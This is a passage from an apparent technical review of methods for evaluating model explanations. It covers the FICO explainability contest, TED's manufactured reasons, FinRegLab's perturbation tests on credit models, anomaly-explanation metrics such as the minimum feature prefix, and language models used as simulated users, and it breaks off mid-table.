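Some explanations reveal the model's prediction to the judge. According to one of Russell's counterfactual explanations for the same loans, the model would have predicted "good" if the external risk estimate had been 72 instead of missing. This is very useful to the applicant, who learns that the only problem is a missing record. But a judge can infer from it that the current prediction is "bad" and answer correctly without learning much about the model. Duke's rule for 700 people has the same problem if the judge sees its last clause, which states the prediction. Arya and colleagues do not report how the organisers handled such cases.

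The problem would be worse for anomalies. An anomaly explanation normally accompanies a record that the detector has already flagged, so a judge would have nothing to guess. A researcher could add explanations of normal records, but would need about as many of these as explanations of anomalies. Otherwise, a judge could do well by always guessing "normal", which would be right 99.8% of the time in the card-payment dataset mentioned earlier if the detector flagged only the frauds.

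Guessing a model's output also does not cover everything a loan applicant might want from an explanation. Russell considers three uses: understanding a decision, contesting it, and finding out what to change to get a better result. The judges' task mainly concerns understanding. Contesting a decision requires facts that may be known only to the applicant. If an explanation mentions a missed payment 15 months ago, an applicant who has paid on time for the last 16 months can see that the record is wrong, but a data scientist at FICO cannot.

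### The case for human judges

A data scientist can make a guess from any form of explanation, such as a rule or a list of feature scores, so FICO could use one procedure to judge rules, a points system and a visual tool without ground-truth explanations.

The procedure also tested what the judges could do with an explanation, which is more informative than asking whether they liked it. Arya and colleagues describe an evaluation based on opinions, from a company's IT division where a model sorted customer complaints into categories. Experts considered about 80% of one method's explanations of misclassified complaints reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier approach similar to LIME. That result matters if the aim is to build trust, but an explanation can sound reasonable and still misdescribe the model. In the FICO task, an explanation that misled the judges about the model would usually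 have lost points.

Asking judges to guess the model's decision can also expose inconsistent reasons. Chen and colleagues give the example of a lender whose model rejects one applicant for having "too many accounts open" but accepts another with the same number. A judge who learned this reason from the first case and applied it to the second would guess wrong. Timing the judges is also sensible, since a fraud investigator with a long queue can't spend an hour on each explanation.

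Arya and colleagues conclude that models people can read directly may offer an appealing combination of accuracy and explainability, and that decision-makers may prefer them, particularly under time pressure. The contest supports the first conclusion better than the second, because we can't tell from the judges' guesses and times which explanation they would choose to work with. FICO also did not disclose the scores, even to IBM, so we don't know how large the winning margin was or whether IBM's advantage came mostly from speed.

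For the same reason, nobody can rerun the judging on a new explanation method and compare the result with the 2018 entries, which have no published scores. New judges might read faster than FICO's or know less about credit, and without the original scores a researcher could not correct for this. The researcher would have to show the old entries and the new method to the same new panel, in effect holding another contest. An automated test, such as one that changes an applicant's data and reruns the model, is much easier to repeat.

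### Reasons manufactured from rules

Some researchers who wanted to score explanations on the FICO data created the missing reasons themselves. Hind and colleagues at IBM needed them for TED, a method that learns to give explanations from training data in which every decision comes with a reason, such as "insufficient salary". TED treats each pair of decision and reason as one category and trains an ordinary classifier to predict it. Researchers can then score the explanations by counting how many match the recorded reasons.

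Hind and colleagues used IBM's two winning rules to create the reasons. TED requires every outcome to agree with its reason, so they first changed the outcome of every loan that contradicted the rules. Since the rules are right about 72% of the time, this must have changed roughly 28% of the outcomes. They then gave each loan one of eight reasons. Two are for good outcomes, one for each rule. The other six are for bad outcomes and record which rule applied, which depends on the number of accounts, and whether the applicant failed that rule's condition on the risk estimate, its condition on debt, or both.

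A hypothetical borrower has 25 accounts in good standing, a risk estimate of 65 and debt at 50% of the limit, and made every payment on time. The rules predict "bad", so the outcome changes from "good" to "bad". A low risk estimate is then recorded as the ground-truth explanation for a default that never happened.

TED gave the recorded reason for 99.4% of the test cases. Hind and colleagues warn that this may be "artificially high" because of how they made the data. Altering the outcomes had removed almost everything that made repayment hard to predict. A standard classifier trained without the reasons predicted the altered outcomes with 99.2% accuracy, compared with about 74% for the best models on the real outcomes.

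Hind, Wei and Zhang changed the approach in their follow-up. They pointed out that explaining why a person defaulted, given only the loan application, "is not a trivial matter", and simulated a loan officer's decisions instead. They removed the external risk estimate, which made explanations opaque, and learned two new rules from the FICO data. They then rounded the thresholds to make the rules look more human, so that an average account age of 52 months, for example, became 48. An applicant now needed one of the following:

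- debt of no more than 60% of the credit limit, more than 85% of accounts never late, an average account age above 48 months, and no late payments in the past year
- debt of no more than 40% of the credit limit and no credit inquiries in the past two years

These rules replaced both the original outcomes and the missing reasons. The basic version has nine possible reasons, two for approval and seven for denial. If an applicant with medium debt fails several of the other conditions, the label includes only the first one in a fixed order. Labels in other versions include more of the failed conditions, which raises the number of possible reasons to over 30. The same denied applicant can therefore have a different ground-truth explanation in each version. In the basic version, a method would lose marks for naming a condition the applicant had failed if the applicant had also failed one earlier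 in the order.

The manufactured labels did allow experiments that would be difficult with real ones. To imitate loan officers who disagree, Hind, Wei and Zhang randomly varied the thresholds and categories behind the labels. TED's accuracy fell gradually, and with classifiers built from decision trees it stayed close to that of an "oracle" that knew the original rules. The researchers also deleted 90% of the reasons from the training data, and accuracy dropped only slightly for most classifiers. These results are encouraging for a bank whose officers apply a short written policy, but they are weaker evidence about officers who rely on experience. The tests also probably favour tree-based classifiers, since a decision tree can easily represent the rules that produced the labels. Hind and colleagues expected this advantage before running them.

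The two sets of rules can also contradict each other. An invented applicant might have 30 accounts in good standing, a risk estimate of 72 and debt at 62% of the credit limit. IBM's winning rules give the outcome "good" because the applicant satisfies the first rule, but under the follow-up's rules the bank denies the application because of high debt. The first set predicts actual repayment with 72% accuracy and the second with 71%, so the loan data give almost no basis for preferring one set of reasons to the other.

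## The FinRegLab study: testing credit explanations by changing the inputs

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group in Washington, tested explanations of credit decisions by changing the model's inputs, without using human judges or manufactured reasons. If a tool identifies high card debt as a reason a model rejected an applicant, a researcher can lower the debt in the applicant's record, run the model again and see how far the predicted risk falls. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) presents these tests as evidence that researchers can evaluate explanation tools systematically without knowing the correct explanations.

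### The applicants, the models and the tools

American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and regulators discourage listing more than four. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner, Stark and colleagues therefore had each tool identify four features per rejected applicant.

The researchers used credit-bureau records of more than 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012. The records have 652 features, including balances and past missed payments, and show whether the person defaulted within two years. The researchers trained two simple models on 44 of the features, a logistic regression and a small neural network. They trained two complex models on all 652, a larger neural network and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The complex models ranked borrowers better, with AUCs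 of 0.86 and 0.87, versus 0.80 and 0.82 for the simple ones.

The team then chose 3,000 applicants whose default risk was above 10% according to XGBoost, and treated them as rejected. Five companies and the team supplied nine sets of explanations, six made with SHAP and three with LIME. Every tool had to explain the same models, which the FICO contest did not require.

Four of the SHAP sets listed the features that raised the applicant's predicted risk the most. The other two ranked features by the absolute size of their scores, so a feature that greatly lowered the risk could appear as a reason for rejection. Two of the three LIME sets had the same flaw.

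### From a named feature to a change in predicted risk

The main test of fidelity has four steps:

1. The tool names four features and the direction in which each affects the risk.
2. The researchers move each numerical feature by one standard deviation in the favourable direction, without going beyond the lowest or highest value in the data. They reverse yes-or-no features and pick a new category at random for the rest.
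3. They run the model on the altered record and compare the new risk with the old one.
4. They repeat the process with four random features, and again with the four features that correlate most closely with the named ones.

As an invented example of the comparison, suppose a model predicts a risk of 5%, plus 4 points for each missed payment, 0.3 points for each percent of the credit limit in use and 1 point for each recent credit inquiry. An applicant with 3 missed payments, 80% of the limit in use and 4 inquiries has a risk of 5 + 12 + 24 + 4 = 45%. If the standard deviations are 2 payments, 30% of the limit and 2 inquiries, lowering each feature by one standard deviation reduces the risk by 8, 9 and 2 points respectively.

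If a tool names missed payments and credit use, changing those two inputs lowers the applicant's risk by 17 points, to 28%. If another tool names missed payments and inquiries, changing those lowers the risk by 10 points. Changing a random pair lowers it by about 12.7 points on average, so the second tool does worse than chance, even though both features it named did raise the applicant's risk.

A fall in risk means little without the random comparison. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that existing tests of this kind, applied to image classifiers, often don't reliably distinguish valid explanations from random ones.

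Blattner and colleagues also ran a test without changing any inputs. For each rejected applicant, they found another real applicant with nearly the same values on the four features the tool had named, and checked whether the model would accept that applicant. If the model often did, the tool must have missed something that mattered.

| Model and tool | Neighbours accepted | Average change in predicted risk | Applicants moved below the 10% threshold |
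|---|---|---|---|
| Complex: SHAP, features that raise risk | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| Complex: LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Complex: random features | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic: SHAP, features that raise risk | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
| Logistic: LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
| Logistic: random features | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

On the complex models, these SHAP tools always beat both baselines, the random and the correlated features. LIME beat each baseline only 56% of the time. Part of this gap probably comes from the ranking rule rather than from LIME itself. The model accepted 15% to 24% of neighbours in the two SHAP sets ranked by absolute size, compared with 20% in the best LIME set.

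On the logistic regression, LIME wins the main test but loses the neighbour test. It may do better on the main test because the linear model it fits suits a logistic regression.

The researchers also used SHAP to decide which direction was favourable for the random and correlated features. Where SHAP's direction is wrong, those features become easier to outperform. The comparison therefore depends partly on SHAP, which is itself one of the methods being tested.

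The team measured consistency by counting how many of the four features two tools had in common for the same applicant. Pairs of the better SHAP tools shared 2.4 on the logistic regression and 1.8 on the complex models, while pairs of LIME tools shared 1.1 and 0.3. Agreement rose when the team counted related features as the same. When features were grouped into four broad loan categories, LIME pairs matched on 2.4 of 4 for the complex models, but with so few categories many matches will happen by chance. Blattner and colleagues add that consistency is desirable only among tools with high fidelity, since nobody would want a good tool to agree with one that picks features at random.

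### Altered records that resemble no real person

Changing one feature at a time can produce an impossible applicant, such as one whose loan has been 90 days late but never 60 days late. A model learns from real applicants, so its output for an impossible one may mean little. FinRegLab kept each feature within its observed range, but this does not rule out impossible combinations.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how common such records can be. Adding random noise to five features of an American census dataset made 73% of the altered records impossible, mostly because capital gains or losses became negative. If both start at zero, noise makes at least one of them negative three times out of four. FinRegLab's limits would prevent this error. But Burger also altered the radius and perimeter of tumours, which are almost perfectly correlated. Changing them independently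 made 66% of the results unusual compared with real tumours, but only 12% were unusual when he preserved the correlation.

The problem is worse for anomaly detectors. An unrealistic replacement may push a lending model's estimate up or down, but it tends to raise a detector's score, because that score measures strangeness. Suppose an explanation of the clinic's record correctly identifies the weight of 154 kg as the anomaly, and a researcher replaces it with an average 75 kg. The index should now be about 24, but the record still lists 50. A detector that has learned how height, weight and index are related may score the altered record as high as the original, so the correct explanation would fail the test.

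The same thing happens with images. Tritscher and colleagues took a photograph of wire mesh with a bent wire and replaced the damaged region with average pixel values. This removed the bent wire but left a patch that doesn't look like mesh, which a detector may still flag. By contrast, replacing a dog in a photograph with average values is enough for testing a dog classifier, because it removes the dog.

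Some tests do not even distinguish a record that became more normal from one that became stranger. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, explains a fraud detector's scores, replaces the five most important features of a payment with their medians, and computes

relative change = |new score − old score| / |old score|

The denominator includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The numerator is an absolute value, so it discards the sign of the change. If the score rises by 20% because the medians clash with the rest of the payment, the explanation gets the same credit as if the score had fallen by 20%.

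*Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) avoids the problem by running the test in reverse. It starts with normal records and pushes the supposedly important features outside the range the detector has learned as normal. On average, this raised the detector's score 1.5 times as much as changing random features did, and it produced the larger rise in 69% of records. The test uses the detector's sensitivity to unusual values, but it can't check the explanation of a particular anomaly.

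### Features that stand in for one another

If a model uses both 60-day and 90-day late payments, lowering only one may barely change the predicted risk, because the other still counts against the applicant. Both features then look unimportant, though late payments may be the main reason for the rejection. This helps explain why even FinRegLab's best tool moved only 15% of applicants below the threshold on the complex models. A neighbour who matches the applicant on four features usually resembles them on many correlated features too, and the model rejected 96% of the neighbours found with the better SHAP tools. Blattner and colleagues conclude that each named feature also stands for the features correlated with it, and that explaining groups of features may work better.

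Correlation can lead an explanation of an anomaly to the wrong part of the system. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) studied pairs of sensors with related readings, where only the second sensor was anomalous. In some cases, a test based on Shapley values, which underlie SHAP, wrongly identified the first sensor as anomalous with a probability that approached 1 as the anomaly grew.

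Changing the inputs might not expose such a mistake. Suppose two thermometers in one room read 20° and 35°, and a detector flags the difference. Changing the good reading to 35° removes the difference just as well as changing the bad one to 20°.

### The choice of replacement value

The three-feature model also shows how much depends on what replaces the original value. Suppose the median applicant has no missed payments, uses 50% of the limit and has 1 inquiry. The table gives the fall in risk, in points, for three ways of changing each feature:

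| Feature | Lower by one standard deviation | Replace with the median | Replace with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Credit use | 9 | 9 | 24 |
| Inquiries | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Missed payments matter most if the researcher uses medians, and credit use matters most otherwise. Neither answer is a mistake, because each describes a different change to the applicant's data.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same problem when they compared more than 15 explanation methods on an image classifier. The methods' ranking depended on what replaced the important pixels. They also proved that this happens with a linear model. Replacing a pixel with zero changes the output by the pixel's weight times its value, which favours methods that multiply the two. Adding random noise changes the output by an amount that depends only on the weight,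 which favours methods that report only the model's sensitivity. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) therefore uses two kinds of replacement, which at least shows readers whether the ranking stays the same.

### Repairs, and how well they suit detectors

Burger's remedy is to draw altered records from the 150 real records nearest to the case. None of the altered records were impossible, and a simple anomaly detector flagged only 4% of them, compared with 36% of the records LIME generates by default. This method would suit FinRegLab's applicants, but it may not suit an anomaly, which has few real records near it and may differ from the nearest normal ones in many ways.

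Another approach is to change the model. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) describes an earlier method, ROAR, which retrains the model on data with the important features removed. *F-Fidelity* (2024) instead fine-tunes the model so that altered inputs are less unfamiliar to it. Both methods end up testing a somewhat different model from the original. Training an anomaly detector to accept strange inputs could also weaken the behaviour that needs explaining.

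Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores*, designed a way to choose replacement values specifically for anomaly detectors. They hold some features fixed and search for nearby values of the others that make the anomaly score as low as possible. Tritscher and colleagues built this into SHAP and scored the results against ground truth, with 100 as a perfect score. On accounting fraud, the method scored 88.6, compared with 74.4 for average values and 82.1 for zeros. On the wire-mesh images, it came last with 57.7, because the search had exploited weaknesses in the detector by finding images that looked identical to the damaged ones but were scored as normal.

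Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, let the detector supply the replacement. Their autoencoder listens to a machine that planes wood, and they replace the suspicious parts of a recording with the autoencoder's own reconstruction, which should sound more normal. Their measure is

faithfulness = max(1 − E₂/E₁, 0)

where E₁ is the rebuilding error before the replacement and E₂ the error after it. If the error falls from 0.10 to 0.04, the score is 0.6. If it rises, the score is 0, so a replacement that makes the recording stranger earns nothing. The most faithful explanation was a map of where the rebuilding error was largest. But replacing exactly those parts with the reconstruction removes the largest errors almost by definition, so the test probably favours that map.

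D'Amicantonio and Bondarev add a stricter comparison. They represent a video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, delete part of the graph, and use a generative model to rebuild the detector's input from the rest. Deleting the chains that lead to an outcome changed the scores of all six detectors far more than deleting the same number of random items. Both deletions altered the input by about the same amount, so the detectors were not just reacting to the size of the change. But this result depends on how the generator is trained. When the researchers trained it to make the deletions produce different inputs, the scores followed the size of the change and not the content removed.

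### Reasons for a decision and causes of an event

Fidelity is a sensible goal for credit decisions, because the law requires lenders to give their reasons and the model makes the decision. If a model penalises an applicant for many inquiries, the inquiries are a reason for the rejection even if they have nothing to do with whether people repay. Blattner and colleagues say they cannot confirm which features cause defaults. Other researchers use stronger language for the same kind of test. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025), for example, calls it a measure of "correctness", but defines this as finding the features that influence the model's prediction.

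Someone investigating an anomaly usually wants to know what happened, and changing the detector's inputs can't establish that. Ozechi's fraud detector had an F1 score of only 0.27 in the first test period and 0.20 in the last, so even a perfectly faithful explanation would often describe a false alarm. When Ozechi retrained the detector, the old explanations were less faithful to the retrained version than new ones were, though the frauds had not changed.

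In the clinic, changing the weight to 70 kg and recalculating the index would lower the anomaly score by the same amount whether the recorded weight was correct or a typing error.

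## A simulated analyst who sees one feature at a time

When a detector flags a record, an analyst usually investigates whether it is a real problem. An analyst with too many features to look through may dismiss an intrusion that the detector has caught. In 2015, Siddiqui and colleagues at Oregon State University proposed scoring an explanation by how quickly it helps an analyst recognise a true anomaly. They believed this was the first quantitative method for evaluating any kind of anomaly explanation. Testing human experts on thousands of datasets would have been impractical, so they trained a program to simulate the analyst.

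### From an ordered list to a score

The test applies to sequential feature explanations, which are ordered lists of features with the most important first:

E = (e₁, e₂, …, e_k)

The analyst sees the flagged record's value for e₁, then its value for e₂, and so on until there is enough evidence to decide. The minimum feature prefix, MFP(x, a, E), is the number of features in E that analyst a must see before recognising x as an anomaly. A lower number is better, assuming that each extra feature requires more effort from the analyst.

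The simulated analyst is a function

A(x, S) = P(normal | x_S)

which estimates the probability that x is normal from the features in the set S alone. It recognises an anomaly once this probability falls to a threshold τ or below. With τ = 0.1, the analyst must be at least 90% confident that the record is anomalous. Suppose two methods put the features of the same record in different orders:

| Features revealed | Confidence with ordering A | Confidence with ordering B |
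|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.92 | not needed |
| **MFP** | **3** | **2** |

Since nobody knows how confident a real analyst would need to be, Siddiqui and colleagues averaged the MFP over required confidences of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Ordering A needs three features at every level, so its average is 3. Ordering B needs one feature at 0.7 and 0.8 and two at 0.9, for an average of about 1.3.

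### Making the anomalies and the analyst

To get enough labelled anomalies, the team started with ordinary classification datasets, which they called mother sets. They treated one or more classes as anomalous and the rest as normal, then sampled the data so that anomalies were rare. In a table of flower measurements, for example, one species could serve as the anomaly. Seven mother sets, some adapted from problems of predicting a number, produced more than 10,000 benchmarks. The 1,600 made from a dataset called shuttle each have 3,570 to 9,847 points, with 8 to 984 anomalies.

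Siddiqui and colleagues used the same labels to build the simulated analyst. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to distinguish the anomalous classes from the normal ones. Because the analyst has to judge a record from the features seen so far, they trained a separate forest of 500 trees for every possible subset of the features.

The forests learn which features indicate an anomaly, so the researchers need only the usual labels, not a ground-truth explanation.

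### Four ways to order the features

Siddiqui and colleagues compared four methods. All of them use f, the detector's estimate of how densely the data lie around a point, and need a detector that can compute f for any subset of the features. The team chose one that averages up to 45 mixtures of bell-shaped distributions.

| Method | Order of the features |
|---|---|
| Independent marginal | lowest f(x_j) first |
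| Sequential marginal | next comes the unlisted feature j with the lowest f(x_E, x_j) |
| Independent dropout | highest f(x₋ⱼ) − f(x) first |
| Sequential dropout | next comes the unlisted feature j with the highest f(x without E and j) |

Here x_j is the record's value for feature j, x₋ⱼ is the record without that feature, and E is the set of features already listed. The marginal methods favour features whose values are unusual on their own, while the dropout methods favour those whose removal makes the rest of the record look normal.

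In the clinic's record, a body mass index of 50 is very rare, so both marginal methods would list it early. But removing the index makes the record only slightly less anomalous, because a weight of 154 kg is still strange for a height of 1.75 m. Removing the weight instead still leaves the index of 50. Every dropout score is therefore small, and slight errors in the estimated density could determine the order of the features.

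The sequential marginal method can also detect unusual combinations of features. A height of 1.90 m and a weight of 50 kg are each fairly ordinary, but very few people have both. Once the method has listed the height, it will probably list the weight next, whereas the independent version might put an unusual age between them. The sequential method still chooses its first feature without considering combinations, so that first choice can be poor.

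### The results

The team computed explanations for the true anomalies that the detector ranked among the most anomalous 10% of points. They compared the four methods with random orderings and with an oracle that used the simulated analyst to pick the most convincing features.

All four methods beat random orderings. The marginal methods were never significantly worse than the dropout methods, and were significantly better on four of the seven mother sets. On shuttle, the marginal methods came close to the oracle, while the dropout methods were closer to random. The sequential methods did about as well as the independent ones, except on one mother set, where the sequential marginal method had a small advantage.

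The oracle needed only about one feature on most mother sets, so the benchmarks are a weak test of whether a method can find combinations of features. Finding the right first feature is usually enough.

The team also used data from the 1999 KDD Cup, a contest in detecting network intrusions. Their part had about 620,000 web connections, about 4,000 of them intrusions, with 41 features each. Since 41 features have more than two trillion subsets, they trained forests only for the about 7,500 subsets that came up. Both marginal methods had an average MFP close to 1, and the dropout methods did much worse. The explanations started from an unusually good detector, which had ranked every intrusion near the top.

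### When the detector and the analyst disagree

The oracle clearly beat the best of the four methods on three of the seven mother sets. To find out whether the detector was responsible, Siddiqui and colleagues replaced f with the analyst's probabilities. The sequential marginal method then nearly matched the oracle on all but one mother set and often beat the independent version. Much of the shortfall had therefore come from the detector, which differed from the analyst in what it scored as anomalous.

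In a 2019 journal version, Siddiqui and colleagues added a method that searches many orderings for one that leads the detector to rate the record as anomalous after as few features as possible. It did better than the simpler methods by the detector's standard, especially on the yeast and shuttle mother sets, but it never beat the best of them by the analyst's standard and was significantly worse on yeast and shuttle. The search had fitted the explanations more closely to the detector's ratings, which differed from the analyst's. The method improved when the team again substituted the analyst's probabilities, but the sequential marginal method usually stayed slightly ahead, so the mismatch between detector and analyst explains only part of the result.

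### Recognising an anomaly without learning what is wrong

An analyst can recognise an anomaly from a feature that does little to explain it. In the clinic example, the index of 50 might be enough to convince the analyst, which would give an MFP of 1. A list that starts with height and weight might have an MFP of 2, even though it comes closer to the typing error.

The simulated analyst can also learn irrelevant clues. Suppose a temporary clerk made nearly all the labelled typing errors and entered few correct records. The forests would learn to classify that clerk's records as errors, so a list that started with the clerk's name could get a perfect score even though a doctor couldn't tell from it which measurement was wrong.

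False alarms do not count towards the MFP. A method that lists the most incriminating features first could lead an analyst to accuse the employee who had an innocent reason for printing so much, and its score would be no worse. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of false alarms need a different test, which would measure how soon an analyst can safely stop looking.

Counting features is also a rough way to measure effort. A body mass index takes a second to read, but an unfamiliar network statistic might take several minutes to look up. FICO avoided this problem by timing its human judges.

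### A second simulated analyst

*Why is this an Anomaly?* (Mokoena, 2019), a thesis at the University of the Witwatersrand, criticised both the analyst and the score. The forests did not allow for the rarity of anomalies, which biased them towards classifying records as normal. Their training data also included the records they later classified. The MFP score depends only on when the analyst's confidence first reaches the threshold. Confidences of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.82 give an MFP of 4 at a threshold of 0.8, and so do confidences of 0.7, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.95.

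Mokoena trained a new analyst on balanced samples that left out the record under test. The new score was the area under a graph of the analyst's confidence against the number of features revealed, divided by the number of features. Mokoena also tried several detectors, with these results on shuttle:

| Detector | Sequential marginal approach | Sequential dropout approach |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of distributions, as in 2015 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
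| Isolation forest | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Random orderings scored 0.77. With the 2015 detector, the marginal approach beat the dropout approach on all seven of Mokoena's mother sets, six of which Siddiqui and colleagues had also used. The main finding of Siddiqui and colleagues therefore held with a different analyst and a different score. But on the shuttle data, the advantage disappeared with an isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a point from the rest. It reversed with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data. The recommendation to use marginal methods therefore seems to depend on the detector.

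The area also has a weakness, because it includes features an analyst might never look at. On one mother set, the first feature chosen by the best method gave an average confidence of 0.85, compared with 0.42 for a random first feature. The areas were much closer, at 0.83 and 0.78, because random orderings catch up as more features appear. Mokoena therefore advises looking at the whole graph. *Why is this an anomaly?* (Mokoena, Celik and Marivate, 2022) nevertheless calls the area a better measure than the MFP.

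The graphs also show that extra features can lower the analyst's confidence. For one method, average confidence peaked at 0.88 after two features and fell to 0.85 once the analyst had seen them all. The MFP counts an anomaly as recognised when confidence first crosses the threshold, even if the remaining features would have brought it back below.

### Comparing simulated users with people

Siddiqui and colleagues still listed tests with human experts as future work in 2019. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) compared simulated users with people in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, using explanations of ordinary predictions rather than anomalies. They trained a separate program for each type of explanation and gave it the same kind of information as the human participants.

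In one task, the user had to say whether raising a certain feature would increase a model's output. In another, the user had to say whether the model's training data contained a systematic error, in which the average age had replaced some people's real ages. The team recruited 80 people online for each task, 20 for each type of explanation. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Explanation | Raising a feature: program | Raising a feature: people | Data error: program | Data error: people |
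|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Additive model | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The programs correctly predicted that LIME would help people most with the first task, and that SHAP and the additive model would help most with the second. They did not correctly predict small differences. On the first task, the program did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, but people did slightly worse with SHAP.

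The programs were also far more accurate than the people. The programs' scores show that an explanation contains the necessary information, but a person may not be able to extract it. Likewise, a human analyst might need several features to recognise an anomaly that a random forest recognises from one. Chen, Johnson and colleagues recommend using simulated users to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

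### Language models in the analyst's chair

A language model can read an explanation in words and needs no special training for each type of explanation. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a human study of two kinds of explanation with seven language models in place of the people, and reproduced most of the original conclusions.

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested 14 models on adaptations of five human studies. The average rank correlation between the models' results and the human results was 0.65. This average is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because three of the studies compared only three conditions. A random order of three items has a positive correlation with the true order half the time and matches it exactly one time in six. Results also varied by task. Claude Opus 4.8 and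 Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human order exactly in two studies, but had a correlation of −0.5 in another, where participants used explanations to improve a model.

Kenny and colleagues also work out when a simulated ranking is sure to be right. If μ₁ and μ₂ are people's average results with two explanations, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the simulator's errors on them, the order is safe whenever

|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

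A simulator that overrates both explanations by the same amount will still rank them correctly. Ranking is easiest when the explanations are very different, such as a worked example and no explanation at all. The four methods of Siddiqui and colleagues all return lists of the same features, so they may differ too little for a language model to rank them reliably. The MFP would be harder still to reproduce, because it is a quantity and not just an order. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found, in an experiment on judging news headlines, that language models can recover the direction of an effect but not necessarily its size.

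None of the five human studies involved anomalies. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) comes closer. It uses a language model to score reports on security alerts against a checklist, and compares those scores with ratings from five people. But the model scores a finished report, whereas the simulated analyst of 2015 had to judge the anomaly itself.

Language models can also do well without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended an earlier test, *ConSim* (2025). The simulator had to predict the outputs of a program that sorts texts into categories. The program misclassified half of the chosen texts, so a simulator that always gave the true category would score 0.5. With no explanations and no examples of the program's behaviour, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They apparently made many of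 the same mistakes as the program, and explanations usually changed their answers very little.

*ConSim* had tried to prevent this by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_1". Poché and colleagues then tested a deliberately useless explanation that only revealed which category each label stood for. It beat every real concept-based method, the kind *ConSim* was designed to test. They recommend including such an explanation in every test of this kind. One could check the MFP similarly by putting a feature that explains nothing, such as the clerk's name, at the top of the list and seeing whether the score improves.

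## Comparing methods on tables where the relevant features are known

The simulated analyst works without correct explanations, but researchers who build a table themselves know the correct explanations because they choose which features make a row anomalous. They can then check whether an explanation method names those features. *A Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Explanation Algorithms* (Myrtakis, Christophides and Simon, 2021) applies this test to four explanation methods and three detectors. It also uses real tables, for which the correct explanations had to come from a detector.

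### An anomaly that only a pair of features reveals

Suppose a company records three measurements from a web server that is quiet at night and busy during the day (the numbers are invented):

| Record | Requests per second | CPU use | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, night | 100 | 10% | 21° |
| Normal, night | 110 | 12% | 23° |
| Normal, day | 880 | 90% | 21° |
| Normal, day | 900 | 88% | 22° |
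| Anomalous | 105 | 89% | 22° |

About half of the normal records have close to 100 requests per second, and about half have CPU use near 90%, so each value in the last row is ordinary on its own. But no normal record has both so few requests and such high CPU use. On a plot of requests against CPU use, the normal records form two clusters in opposite corners, and the anomaly is alone in a third corner.

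The subspace {requests, CPU use} therefore serves as the ground-truth explanation. Removing either feature makes the record look normal, and adding the temperature doesn't make it look more anomalous. Like "the weight is wrong for the height" in the clinic example, this explanation doesn't give the cause.

An anomaly can also look normal in every pair of features. Suppose normal records have three yes-or-no features and always contain an even number of yeses. The only normal patterns are then no-no-no, no-yes-yes, yes-no-yes and yes-yes-no, and suppose these are equally common. A record with three yeses breaks the rule, but any two of its values appear together in a quarter of the normal records. A method can find this anomaly only by looking at all three features at once.

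### Where the answers came from

The five synthetic tables come from a 100-feature table made by the creators of HiCS, one of the four explanation methods. They divided the features into groups of two to five and arranged the data in dense clusters within each group. For each group, they picked five random points and moved them away from the clusters, in such a way that the points still look normal to anyone who checks only some of the group's features. Myrtakis and colleagues cut the table into versions with 14 to 100 features and 1,000 rows each.

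The creators had published the groups and the anomalies, but not which anomalies belonged to which group. To match them, Myrtakis and colleagues ran a detector called LOF (local outlier factor) on each group and assigned that group the five highest-scoring points. LOF compares how densely the data lie around a point with how densely they lie around its neighbours. The synthetic answers depend on a detector only for this matching.

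Both the anomalies and their correct explanations in the real tables come from LOF. Two of the tables contain breast cancer data and one contains electricity readings, with 198 to 1,205 rows and 23 to 31 features. The anomalies are the 10% of rows that LOF flagged, so in the cancer tables they are not necessarily the patients with the worst tumours. For each anomaly, Myrtakis and colleagues ran LOF on every set of two, three or four features and recorded the highest-scoring set of each size as the correct answer. For the electricity table, this meant searching 10,879 sets.

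Other researchers had already published answers for these three tables. Myrtakis and colleagues replaced those answers after finding that the published subspaces were not the best ones for most of the anomalies.

### Four search methods, three detectors and one score

A table with 100 features has more than 75 million subspaces of five features, so most explanation methods search only some of them.

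| Method | What it explains | How it searches |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | one anomaly | scores every pair, keeps the best 100, adds a feature to each, and repeats |
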